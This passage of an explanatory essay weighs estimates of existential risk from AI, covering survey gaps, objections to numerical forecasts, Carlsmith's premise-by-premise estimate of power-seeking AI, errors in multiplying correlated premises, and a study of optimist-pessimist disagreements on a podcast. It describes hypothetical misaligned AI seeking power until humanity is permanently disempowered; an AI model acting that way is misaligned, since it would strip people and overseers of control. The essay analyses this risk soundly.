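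Estimates of the risk also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, asked nearly the same question as AI Impacts' 2023 respondents, gave an average answer of 50.5% before the event, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. People who attend an event about extinction are probably more worried than most. The gap may also reflect the organisers' wording, which specified "unimpeded" AI progress, and the two years between the surveys.

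Many forecasts don't specify how people will respond to the risk. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to provoke protective laws before a catastrophe. A low estimate from such a panellist is a poor argument against those laws, because it depends on governments passing them. Williams's estimate of 70% depends on governments not passing them, so he and a panellist who answered 2% might disagree less than it appears.

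Hussein Abbass, a professor of computing at UNSW Canberra, calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific". Narayanan and Kapoor explain the objection in a 2024 essay. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion and a count of asteroids. Extinction by AI has neither past cases nor an accepted theory, so an estimate of its risk is only a feeling expressed as a number. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts have no track record on this kind of question that anyone could use to correct them.

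The objection is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement or make policy depend on whether the true figure is 8% or 12%, but numerical estimates are still useful. If one person calls the risk "serious" and another calls it "remote", they might both mean 3%, and they would find out that they agree only by giving the number. The Forecasting Research Institute also scores its panel on questions that resolve within a few years. This can identify bad forecasters, although someone who is good at predicting next year's benchmark scores may not be good at predicting extinction.

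### Multiplying the premises

A single number also hides which premises someone doubts. Five premises at 80% each give about 33% for the whole argument, and at 50% each about 3%. Even 95% for each leaves a good deal of doubt:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 77%

So Yudkowsky's near-certainty requires him to be very confident of every step. In practice, people disagree more about some premises than others. Someone might give 95% to four of the premises but only 5% to premise 3, because they trust training to produce good goals. Their total is about 4%, close to the 3% for someone who gives every premise 50%. The first person should study how models learn goals, while the second has no more reason to start there than with robot hands or off switches.

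Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered the period up to 2070 and gave these probabilities, each on the assumption that the earlier claims were true:

- People can build AI that plans strategically and has advanced abilities: 65%
- They have strong incentives to build and use it: 80%
- Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use: 40%
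- Some of the misaligned systems seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage: 65%
- This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%
- The loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith had raised his estimate from about 5% to over 10% by 2022, so the original figure is now mainly of historical interest. His method is still useful because a critic can see exactly which figure to dispute.

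Yudkowsky thinks that multiplying the probabilities of separate steps produces estimates that are too low, and Soares criticised Carlsmith's report on those grounds. People rarely give a step a probability as high as 98%, so anyone can make a claim look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived four stages is evidently stronger than he seemed at the start, so his chances at the fifth should have been much better than even.

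The same error is easy to make with robots. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment turns out to be hard, in which case premises 3, 4 and 5 each have a probability of 90%. If it turns out to be easy, each has a probability of 10%. Taken separately, each premise has a 50% chance of being true, and a careless forecaster would multiply:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

The correct calculation treats the two cases separately:

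0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 36.5%

The premises share a cause and tend to be true together, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent gives a result that is too low by a factor of almost three. The multiplication also covers only one route to disaster. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if premises 3 and 4 were false, so its probability has to be added, with an allowance for overlap.

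There is also a bias in the other direction. Psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story more probable than a vague one, even though each added detail can only make it less likely. A vivid account of robots seizing the power stations may persuade someone who doesn't notice how many steps would have to succeed. Writing out the steps corrects that mistake. A forecaster can guard against both biases by also listing the steps that a good outcome would require, and checking that the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to 100%.

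### What divides the camps

Koçak and colleagues tried to find out where the two sides disagree, using transcripts of 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between 2018 and March 2026. Language models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including some premises the guest left unstated. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement.

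This produced 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The models then compared 9,182 pairs of one optimist and one pessimist, and judged that the two really contradicted each other in 82% of them. For those pairs, the models identified the "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the pair settled all their others. About 40% of the roots concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and only 11% values.

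LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both think human extinction would be unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. They disagree over whether its abilities will grow slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and over whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure. When Koçak and colleagues grouped the arguments on each side, the pessimists' most common one was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans, and the optimists' was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Many pessimists are thus defending premise 3 while many optimists are attacking premise 1, which may be why they so often seem not to address each other's arguments.

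The study drew on the guests of one podcast, who are not a sample of experts and may have given a sympathetic interviewer different reasons from the ones that convinced them. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this does not establish that the models classified the disagreements correctly. The models included some made by Anthropic and OpenAI, whose work is part of what the guests were arguing about. Still, an earlier project in which optimists and pessimists debated one another directly for months also traced most of their disagreement to forecasts and causes rather than moral values.

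That finding probably does not extend to Moravec and Sutton. A pessimist could agree with all of Sutton's forecasts, including that machines will inherit the Earth, and still think he was wrong to welcome that outcome. Progress in robotics could settle whether LeCun or Yampolskiy is right about how fast machines improve, but not whether people should be willing to be replaced.
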